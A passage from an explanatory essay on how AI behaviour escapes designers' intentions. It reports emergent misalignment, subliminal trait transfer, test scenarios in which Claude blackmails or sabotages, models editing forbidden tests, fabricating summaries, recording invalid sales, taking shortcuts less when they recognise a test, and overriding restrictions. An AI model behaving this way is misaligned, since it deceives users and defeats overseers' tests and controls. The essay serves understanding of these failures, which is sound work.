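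Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers, but not when trained on right ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers it wrote itself. That makes it unlikely that the models were only copying malice hidden in the training answers.

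Researchers disagree about the explanation. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of components, and found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Amplifying the strongest, which they labelled a "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. On this account, training on bad answers strengthens a kind of character that the model had already learned to represent.

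Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. With the same content, fine-tuning examples written as code also produced about half as much misalignment, on average, as examples written as requests for advice. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

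Dubiński and colleagues' results fit both accounts. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a proposed remedy. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when it was asked to format its answer as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but when the researchers changed "road" to "fishing", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Distance from the training data helps to predict where the bad behaviour appears, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour extends so far beyond bad code or bad recipes. Explaining that may still require something like a learned character.

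The effect is real, but its size is sensitive to details of the set-up, so rates from one set-up are a poor guide to another. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show that a few good examples could undo the damage almost immediately, but much of that apparent recovery turned out to come from differences in the length of the training answers.

If Li's team is right, developers could forecast some of this misbehaviour before they fine-tune a model, which would affect whether they are to blame for it. But they still would not have specified it, since the examples contained flawed code and nothing about Nazis.

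### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that look harmless, unlike the visibly bad data behind emergent misalignment. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without receiving the instruction. Afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

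Gradient descent helps explain this. Let *d* be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting point it shares with the student, and let *g* be the slopes of the model's output on some number prompt, one slope per weight. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by roughly *g·d*, the sum of each slope times the matching entry of *d*. To close the gap, gradient descent moves the student's weights by a small multiple of (*g·d*)*g*. The overlap between this move and *d* is the same multiple of (*g·d*)², which cannot be negative. So a step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to bring its weights closer, and with them its other behaviour. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees this only for the student's first step. The proof also requires a common starting point, which fits the finding that the effect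 is strongest between copies of one model.

In the owl experiment, the teacher has an instruction rather than different weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that such an instruction acts much like adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, did not learn the direction. The researchers could also predict which preferences would transfer. Adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the model by hand did not change its favourite animal, and students did not pick up those preferences from numbers either.

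So the lists carry information in a form a reader would not recognise. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this information is mostly in the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Training that skips those positions mostly removes the effect.

It is less clear how often this would happen outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent directions the change can take. They found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an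 opening line that identified the student as ChatGPT. When the test used the same line, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. When the line instead identified it as Qwen, the model it really was, 0.9% did. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method transferred a meaningful preference in only one of four models, and failed to transfer a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

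Feng and colleagues corrected part of this by tuning the size of the training steps separately for each rank, which Nief's team had not done. The effect was then strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. Full training could also produce the effect, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep weights small strengthened the effect, as did a larger supply of different lists.

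The two-weight model shows why settings like these can matter. If the loss includes a tiny penalty on the sum of the squared weights, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 (sum 0.5) are penalised less than 1 and 0 (sum 1), so training ends very close to an even split wherever it starts. An engineer who adds the penalty for stability, or chooses a low rank to save memory, can affect which feature the model follows or which animal it prefers without having thought about either.

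### How far designers can shape generalisation

Developers also use these spillovers deliberately. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct a failing in Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs on average. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of data:

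| Training data | Tokens | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does not take the bad option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

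Training on thousands of examples of almost exactly the right behaviour removed only about a third of the wrong behaviour. The advice data did far better with a tenth of the text, even though it was ordinary conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, had to make the choice. It also gave the best overall result in a separate, broader audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a final step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

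In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failing arose because nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of chat without tools. When the model had to act on its own, they believe, it fell back on expectations from its earlier training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. If so, this is another case of underdetermination, in which the safety data fitted more than one way of acting as an agent and the earlier text determined which one the model adopted. A second Anthropic experiment supports the general idea. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same fine-tuning in good behaviour.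 The models ended up with different values.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores in realistic tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), partly to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

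Designers can steer what a model learns beyond its examples, but at present they do it largely by trial and measurement. Kutasov's team tried many versions of the data, kept what worked, and said it did not fully understand why some of it worked. A method like this also depends on good tests, and the team could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations it had not tested.

### Is it only a bug, or bad data?

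A sceptic can accept all of these results and still maintain that AI systems only carry out their designers' intentions. The sceptic would say that each case is a fixable mistake, and that nobody ever denied that mistakes are an exception.

Some failures are programming errors. If a programmer had accidentally attached the CoinRun reward to the wall, the agent would have run to the wall, and correcting one line would have solved the problem. But the real code ran as written, and the reward was correct. The training levels were "bad data" only in the sense that they left out a situation that came up later, and every training set leaves out some situations.

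The sceptic's case is stronger for emergent misalignment, because the training examples were deliberately bad and the behaviour does not appear without them. But the same insecure code did little harm when the user in the examples had asked for it. Whether data are bad therefore depends on how a model will generalise from them, and the designers did not know that. In subliminal learning, someone could read every list of numbers in the training data and find nothing to remove.

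Developers also could not prevent unwanted behaviour by limiting models to their training examples. An email filter that could sort only the emails it had trained on would be useless. Designers want training to carry over to new cases, and the process that makes this happen also produces carry-over they don't want.

A policy is an error to fix if someone can say what the system should have done and it did something else. It shows that intentions do not determine behaviour if a different policy would have fitted the same code, data and reward equally well, so that something other than the designer's wish decided between them. A policy can meet one condition without the other. The typing slip would meet only the first, while the coin agent meets both. The agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line meets only the second if its designers had no view on colour and shape, because then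 there was no intention for it to miss.

Good behaviour can meet the second condition too. If the two-weight model had started from 0.6 and −0.4, training would have ended at exactly 1 and 0. The designer would have got the intended policy by luck from the same data, and no test on the training examples would have revealed the difference.

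## Why do AI systems meet the letter of a goal and miss its purpose?

The coin agent went wrong even though its reward was correct. In other cases the score itself is wrong, because it ranks an outcome nobody wanted above one that people did want. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that scores well on the specification but is not what the designers or users intended. *Reward hacking* is specification gaming of the reward, especially during training, though many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

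The problem is older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions an evolutionary program from 1998 that landed simulated aircraft by applying an extremely large force. The number was too big for the simulator, which turned it into zero, so the landing earned a perfect score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a better-known case from 2016, in which the boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published an extensive list of such cases, which researchers still cite.

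### Ten tests, one of them wrong

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and judges it by ten tests. Nine tests are correct, but the tenth has a typo that makes 3 the required answer for the numbers 3 and 5.

| Program | Tests passed | Right answers in use |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the larger number | 9 | All |
| Returns the larger number, except that it returns 3 for 3 and 5 | 10 | All but one pair |
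| Stores the ten expected answers and returns 0 for everything else | 10 | Almost none |

If training gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the correct program, which fails a test, gets the same 0 as a program that crashes. If a model writes a hundred programs, 99 of them correct and one with the special case that lets it pass every test, training makes only the special case more likely. Nobody asked for the special case, and the model doesn't have to want to cheat for this to happen.

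Correcting the tenth test helps less than one might expect. The correct program then passes all ten tests, but so does the list of stored answers once its tenth entry is changed to match the corrected test. A program that is right on nearly every input but wrong on one of the ten still scores below the useless list.

### When is a score safe to push up?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of this problem. They call the score the *proxy* and what people actually want the *true reward*. The two are *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

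J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. Changing from A to B then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. The correct program and the one with the special case are such a pair.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a whole room or leaves it alone. Any increase in that proxy's score then means at least one more clean room, which at least offsets leaving the kitchen dirty.

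That safety disappears if the robot can act randomly. Suppose policy A cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten, while policy B cleans only the attic, every day. Policy A averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, while policy B averages 1 on both. Switching from A to B raises the proxy by 0.1, but the kitchen no longer gets cleaned.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the robot may use any policy that picks actions with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. Restricting the robot to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, doesn't help. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so small shifts in probability can trade a little of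 what the proxy counts for a lot of what it leaves out.

The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and a continuous range of policies. If the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, a second theorem guarantees that some useful unhackable proxy exists. The robot that either cleans a room or leaves it has only eight policies, which is why one of its simplified scores was safe.

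Skalse and colleagues admit that this standard is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though no robot will come across that policy while learning to wash up. Training on a hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers built flawed rewards for nine settings, and the trained systems exploited the flaws in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice. Under it, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. Experiments are needed to find out how often systems exploit flawed scores, because the theorems explain only why flawless ones are rare.

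### Eight opportunities to game a task

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report the fullest set of such experiments on language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings and class three of them as coding (data entry and the two programming settings).

| Setting | Task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the help | Leaving out the link more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
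| Data entry | Summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file | Inventing a summary that passes the automatic check |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should see | Hiding a tip about a better email assistant more often than one about a better assistant for the chat program Slack |
| Sales | Record the day's confirmed sales at the end of a quarter | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
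| Programming, easy | Write a program when one test expects a wrong answer | Passing every test |
| Programming, hard | The same with harder problems | Passing every test |
| Multiple choice, known score | Answer a question when told that a certain wrong answer will score best | Giving the wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more | Choosing the bad action |

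The models came from OpenAI (o3 and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4) and xAI (Grok 4). Each gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file and read the program that would check its work. The program checked only the format and length of each answer, and the model made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

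To test whether training causes this gaming, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was made by giving the first reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B. The later model gamed more in all four pairs. The relative increases ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, with DeepSeek at 56%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%.

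The OLMo result probably understates the effect, since the earlier OLMo model had already learned from the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and R1. Some of the figures may also overstate it, because the earlier models had more trouble making any progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't do a task can't game it either. Part of the increase is therefore a gain in ability, but the comparison does not show how much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports a similar contrast from a different benchmark, with exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning.

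The rise averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding fits the idea that training teaches particular habits, because much of the training was on code. The 43% rise means that training on mathematics and code also changed how models behaved as sales agents and email assistants.

All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. But with more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The Claude models were also at or near their worst with no reasoning.

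The team then told the models not to use the specific exploit, for example not to write special cases for tests. This lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the programming settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real users seldom know in advance which exploit to forbid.

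### When an exploit spreads

A learned exploit can reappear in tasks that never rewarded it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some of the company's computer-use training exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company audited the whole set and removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

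In experiments, exploiting rewards on one task has led to more serious misbehaviour on others. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Carson Denison and others in which models trained on simple tasks with exploitable rewards later exploited more complex ones. Some altered the code that computed their reward and changed other files in ways that avoided detection. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite later work in which exploitable rewards also increased deception and sabotage of code and oversight. The mechanism may resemble that of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers about a narrow subject changed its behaviour on many others.

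It is harder to say how much of the gaming in the eight settings arose this way. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the companies' training exercises, so they could not separate the spread of rewarded exploits from the general effect of learning to reason towards a high score.

### Have later models improved?

The models in these eight settings date mainly from 2025. For their successors, the most detailed record comes from the data company Scale AI, where Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that benchmarks had marked as passes. They counted a violation only when the record showed an exploit, a deliberate choice to use it and an effect on the grade, actual or intended. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, they worked out the share of passed tasks that involved a violation.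 The first two figures in each row below cover the same tasks (49 for Anthropic and 104 for OpenAI), while the last covers only the tasks that the latest model passed (36 and 96):

| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In many violations, the model found the official fix in the project's stored history. A model that stops cheating on a task often fails it, which removes that task from the count. This effect explains little of the fall for Claude, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. However, Luo and colleagues did not equalise conditions such as network access, and they treat the figures as descriptions of particular runs.

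Rates also vary greatly between benchmarks. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which sets much longer software tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a clear exploit in 0.5% of runs, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark's defences caught every exploit the researchers identified, so none of the 1,300 runs earned a reward through one. A model's rate depends on what it has a chance to exploit and what the researchers count as an exploit, so *EvalSafetyGap* is right to warn against pooling such rates.

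The companies' own results also show improvement. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in tests with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in training at or near the lowest rate of any of its recent models.

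Some of the improvement may depend on models recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a tentative experiment on one task with a built-in shortcut. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a substantive choice. A low rate of shortcuts in a test the model can recognise is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

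In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models problems in an environment from which the answers had been carefully removed. Nearly every model still searched for them at some point, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because Gui did not observe the training.

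### Is it obedience?

One explanation for this behaviour would support the claim that AI systems only carry out their designers' intentions, or at least their orders. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, argues that a misbehaving agent is doing "exactly what it was told to do", and adds, "or what it was allowed to do". In Trent's analogy, a navigation system told only to minimise travel time might send a car through a park. On this explanation, the fault would lie with the people who stated their goal badly.

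This fits the boat race well. The score was the program's only information about the task, and circling for power-ups raised it. The program followed the specification but missed the intention, so the case supports the view that machines carry out their instructions, but counts against the view that they do what their designers want.

The sales setting also partly fits. The default instructions made reaching the quota the "top priority" and only told the model to "avoid" discounts above 10%. The model was $45,000 short of the quota, and the only valid sale was worth about $30,000. A model that accepted a sale at a 21% discount therefore had some basis for it in its instructions. When the researchers changed the instructions to say that the model must never accept discounts above 10% under any circumstances, the invalid sales almost stopped.

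The harder test is whether a system uses an exploit that its instructions forbid. Zhong and colleagues built hundreds of tasks to check this from two existing programming benchmarks. They altered each task's tests to contradict its written description, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a second, conflicting one. A program could therefore pass only by violating the description, which the instructions said took priority. In the main experiments, the instructions also told the models to stop and report any flawed test, not to contort their code to pass it, and not to modify the tests.

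GPT-5 still passed 76% of the larger, more realistic tasks when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests conflicted. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions explicitly prohibited. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one case, two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 redefined "equals" so that the value matched any text.

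A defender of the obedience explanation could reply that the models had conflicting orders, since a test is also a kind of instruction. This has some support, because on the short problems with conflicting tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. But the cheating didn't depend on an explicit order to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under each of two looser prompts, one that told them to "pass all tests" and one that left that phrase out.

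The set-up was also inconsistent. Models were instructed to stop at a flawed test, but after each failed submission the program running the experiment reported the failure and let the model try again. When Zhong and colleagues added a command that ended the run and called for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So the lack of a practical way to comply caused some of the cheating, but not all of it.

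A model may also have misunderstood its task. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified following a wrong test by citing "backward compatibility" with older software, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misread the task. Misunderstanding is a much less plausible explanation when a model edits a test after reading an instruction in capital letters not to do so.

Instructions not to hack have also had mixed effects on some later models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, such an instruction lowered the rate of hacking on impossible programming problems from 37.5% to 20% for that model and from 45% to 37.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But on impossible tasks using a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

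Saying that the training reward was the real order, and the written instructions were not, gives up the claim that AI systems only do what they are told. A user who writes "do not modify the tests" has told the system what to do. If the system modifies them because of how it was rewarded in training, the reward explains why it disobeyed the user. This defence also has the weakness of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because if whatever training produced counts as an order, no behaviour could count as disobedience. The coin agent's behaviour did not even match its reward, since it ran past the coin, the only thing that earned any.

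Trent's second phrase, "or what it was allowed to do", avoids these difficulties by using "allowed" to mean both able and permitted. The models could edit the tests because they had write access to the files, but the people in charge had forbidden it. Similarly, a cleaner with a key to every office can read the letters on the desks, but would not be obeying anyone by doing so. Trent's article also conflicts with its own title, because it reports that in controlled tests, leading models often overrode human control or restrictions when this helped them finish a task.

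A model can disobey without having a will, because training strengthened a way of getting high scores, and in some situations that habit outweighs an instruction in the prompt. Trent's advice to limit what agents can reach, instead of relying on instructions, holds up better than the word "obedience". In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing special cases or redefining comparisons. Luo and colleagues had the same difficulty when they repaired benchmarks, because blocking a recorded route to an answer could leave another one open.

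## Do AI systems gain abilities that nobody planned?

Designers would have prevented the exploits in the last section if they could, but training also produces unplanned abilities that they welcome. People often call these abilities "emergent". The word can mean that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger, that nobody aimed for it when building the system, or that a system uses an intended ability to find a solution its designers could not have found themselves.

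Any of these can happen without the others. If developers train a model on multiplication and it goes from failing to succeeding between one version and the next, the ability is sudden but planned. A chatbot might improve gradually at a card game its developers never thought about. Samuel built his checkers program to win, so even when he had not foreseen a particular winning move, he had planned the ability behind it.

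### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. They accepted that larger models improve predictably on many tasks, but argued that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, traces much of the early evidence to BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Its creators measured "linearity", how steadily a score rises with a model's size, and "breakthroughness", the degree to which a score stays flat until a model is large enough and then climbs.

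In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a mistake at one step does not affect the others. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

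| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model that gets each step right half the time would usually score zero on a test of 100 ten-step problems if every step had to be right, so it would seem to lack the ability. If its accuracy per step later rose from 80% to 95%, its score would leap from about 11% to 60%. Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how far each was from the correct answer, rather than as right or wrong, and the sharp jumps became fairly smooth curves. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them strictly enough.

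This explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter. Many users of AI need a completely correct result, just as an account number with one wrong digit is useless. Forecasting also remains difficult even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a developer predicts 95% accuracy per step and is off by up to two percentage points, the success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

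In later research, AI abilities still look hard to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the set-up could change the trend. Progress can also be fast, as it has been in mathematics. Fortune (2026) dates the recent run of mathematical results from mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By May 2026 a model had disproved an 80-year-old research conjecture. Those results would probably fit a smooth curve in hindsight, but nobody could have used that curve in 2025 to predict which conjecture a model would disprove.

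Whether anyone aimed for an ability matters more to the claim about designers' intentions than the dispute about jumps does. Developers can predict an ability without wanting it, and they can be surprised when one they have worked towards for years arrives.

### Work that the models were not built for

In the autumn of 2026, people began using general-purpose language models to read historical ciphers. *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

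Church gave the model one blurry scan from a French army journal of 1969. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that these two skills normally belong to different specialists. According to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026), the model also wrote programs for the analysis and compared the results with historical records. Church then published the transcription, the cipher table and a program that reproduces the solution. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the work and marked the letter as solved. He also corrected the letter's date, which his list had given as 1807.

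Tomokiyo told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. Researchers had already been developing AI systems specifically to break ciphers, but dozens of new solutions came only after the general-purpose models were released. The same AFP report mentions a more traditional system, which historians trained specifically to transcribe 14,600 pages of Latin from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris. It recognises 88% to 94% of characters. GPT-6 Astra's designers, by contrast, wanted a model that could help with almost anything.

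Still, it is hard to prove that nobody aimed for an ability. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training exercises, which may have included cipher puzzles, and any large collection of text contains a great deal about codes. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because models have less relevant data to help with them. That suggests the models are extending what people have already written about codes and history. Even so, Church intended the model to read Marmont's letter, and it would be a stretch to say that OpenAI's designers did.

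Protein design is a similar case, but with more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that use reasoning and code to design protein structures and sequences. Biologists usually do this with specialised models such as RFdiffusion. In one case, the GPT model proposed how a new protein might interact with a receptor on immune cells, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and chemical building blocks that would support that interaction.

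凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of building blocks and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion reported 19%, though in separate experiments. GPT models did better at rewriting parts of existing proteins. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

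OpenAI uses "intrinsic" to mean that the model produces its designs without calling a specialised biology model. OpenAI may still have trained the model on protein problems, as a company that wants its models to do science might well do. The ciphers are therefore better evidence of an ability that nobody targeted. The protein results mainly show that one general system can now do part of a job that people used to build a separate system for.

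### Can a machine anticipate a mathematical truth?

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could follow analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", meaning that it could not reach them before humans did. People have long applied her remark to computers in general. The mathematics of 2026 contradicts that broader claim, though it does not refute what she wrote about the Analytical Engine itself.

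The clearest case is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator, such as a rotation, is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat piece through the centre that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, for example, its axis is an invariant subspace because it stays where it is. In a space with a finite number of dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator has an invariant line, which lets people break a complicated operator into simpler parts.

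The problem asks whether something similar holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. The points of such a space can be endless lists of complex numbers, provided the squares of their sizes add up to a finite total. One operator on these lists moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. It has no invariant line, but the lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace, because they still start with zero afterwards. The full question is whether every bounded operator has a closed invariant subspace other than zero alone and the whole space. An operator is bounded if it cannot stretch a point's distance from zero by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of any sequence of its points that has one.

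*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts earlier attempts to solve the invariant subspace problem. Partial results in 1954 and 1973 showed that the answer is yes for important classes of operator. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no for Banach spaces in general, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces, which are less general. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Enflo proposed another proof of the same result in 2023.

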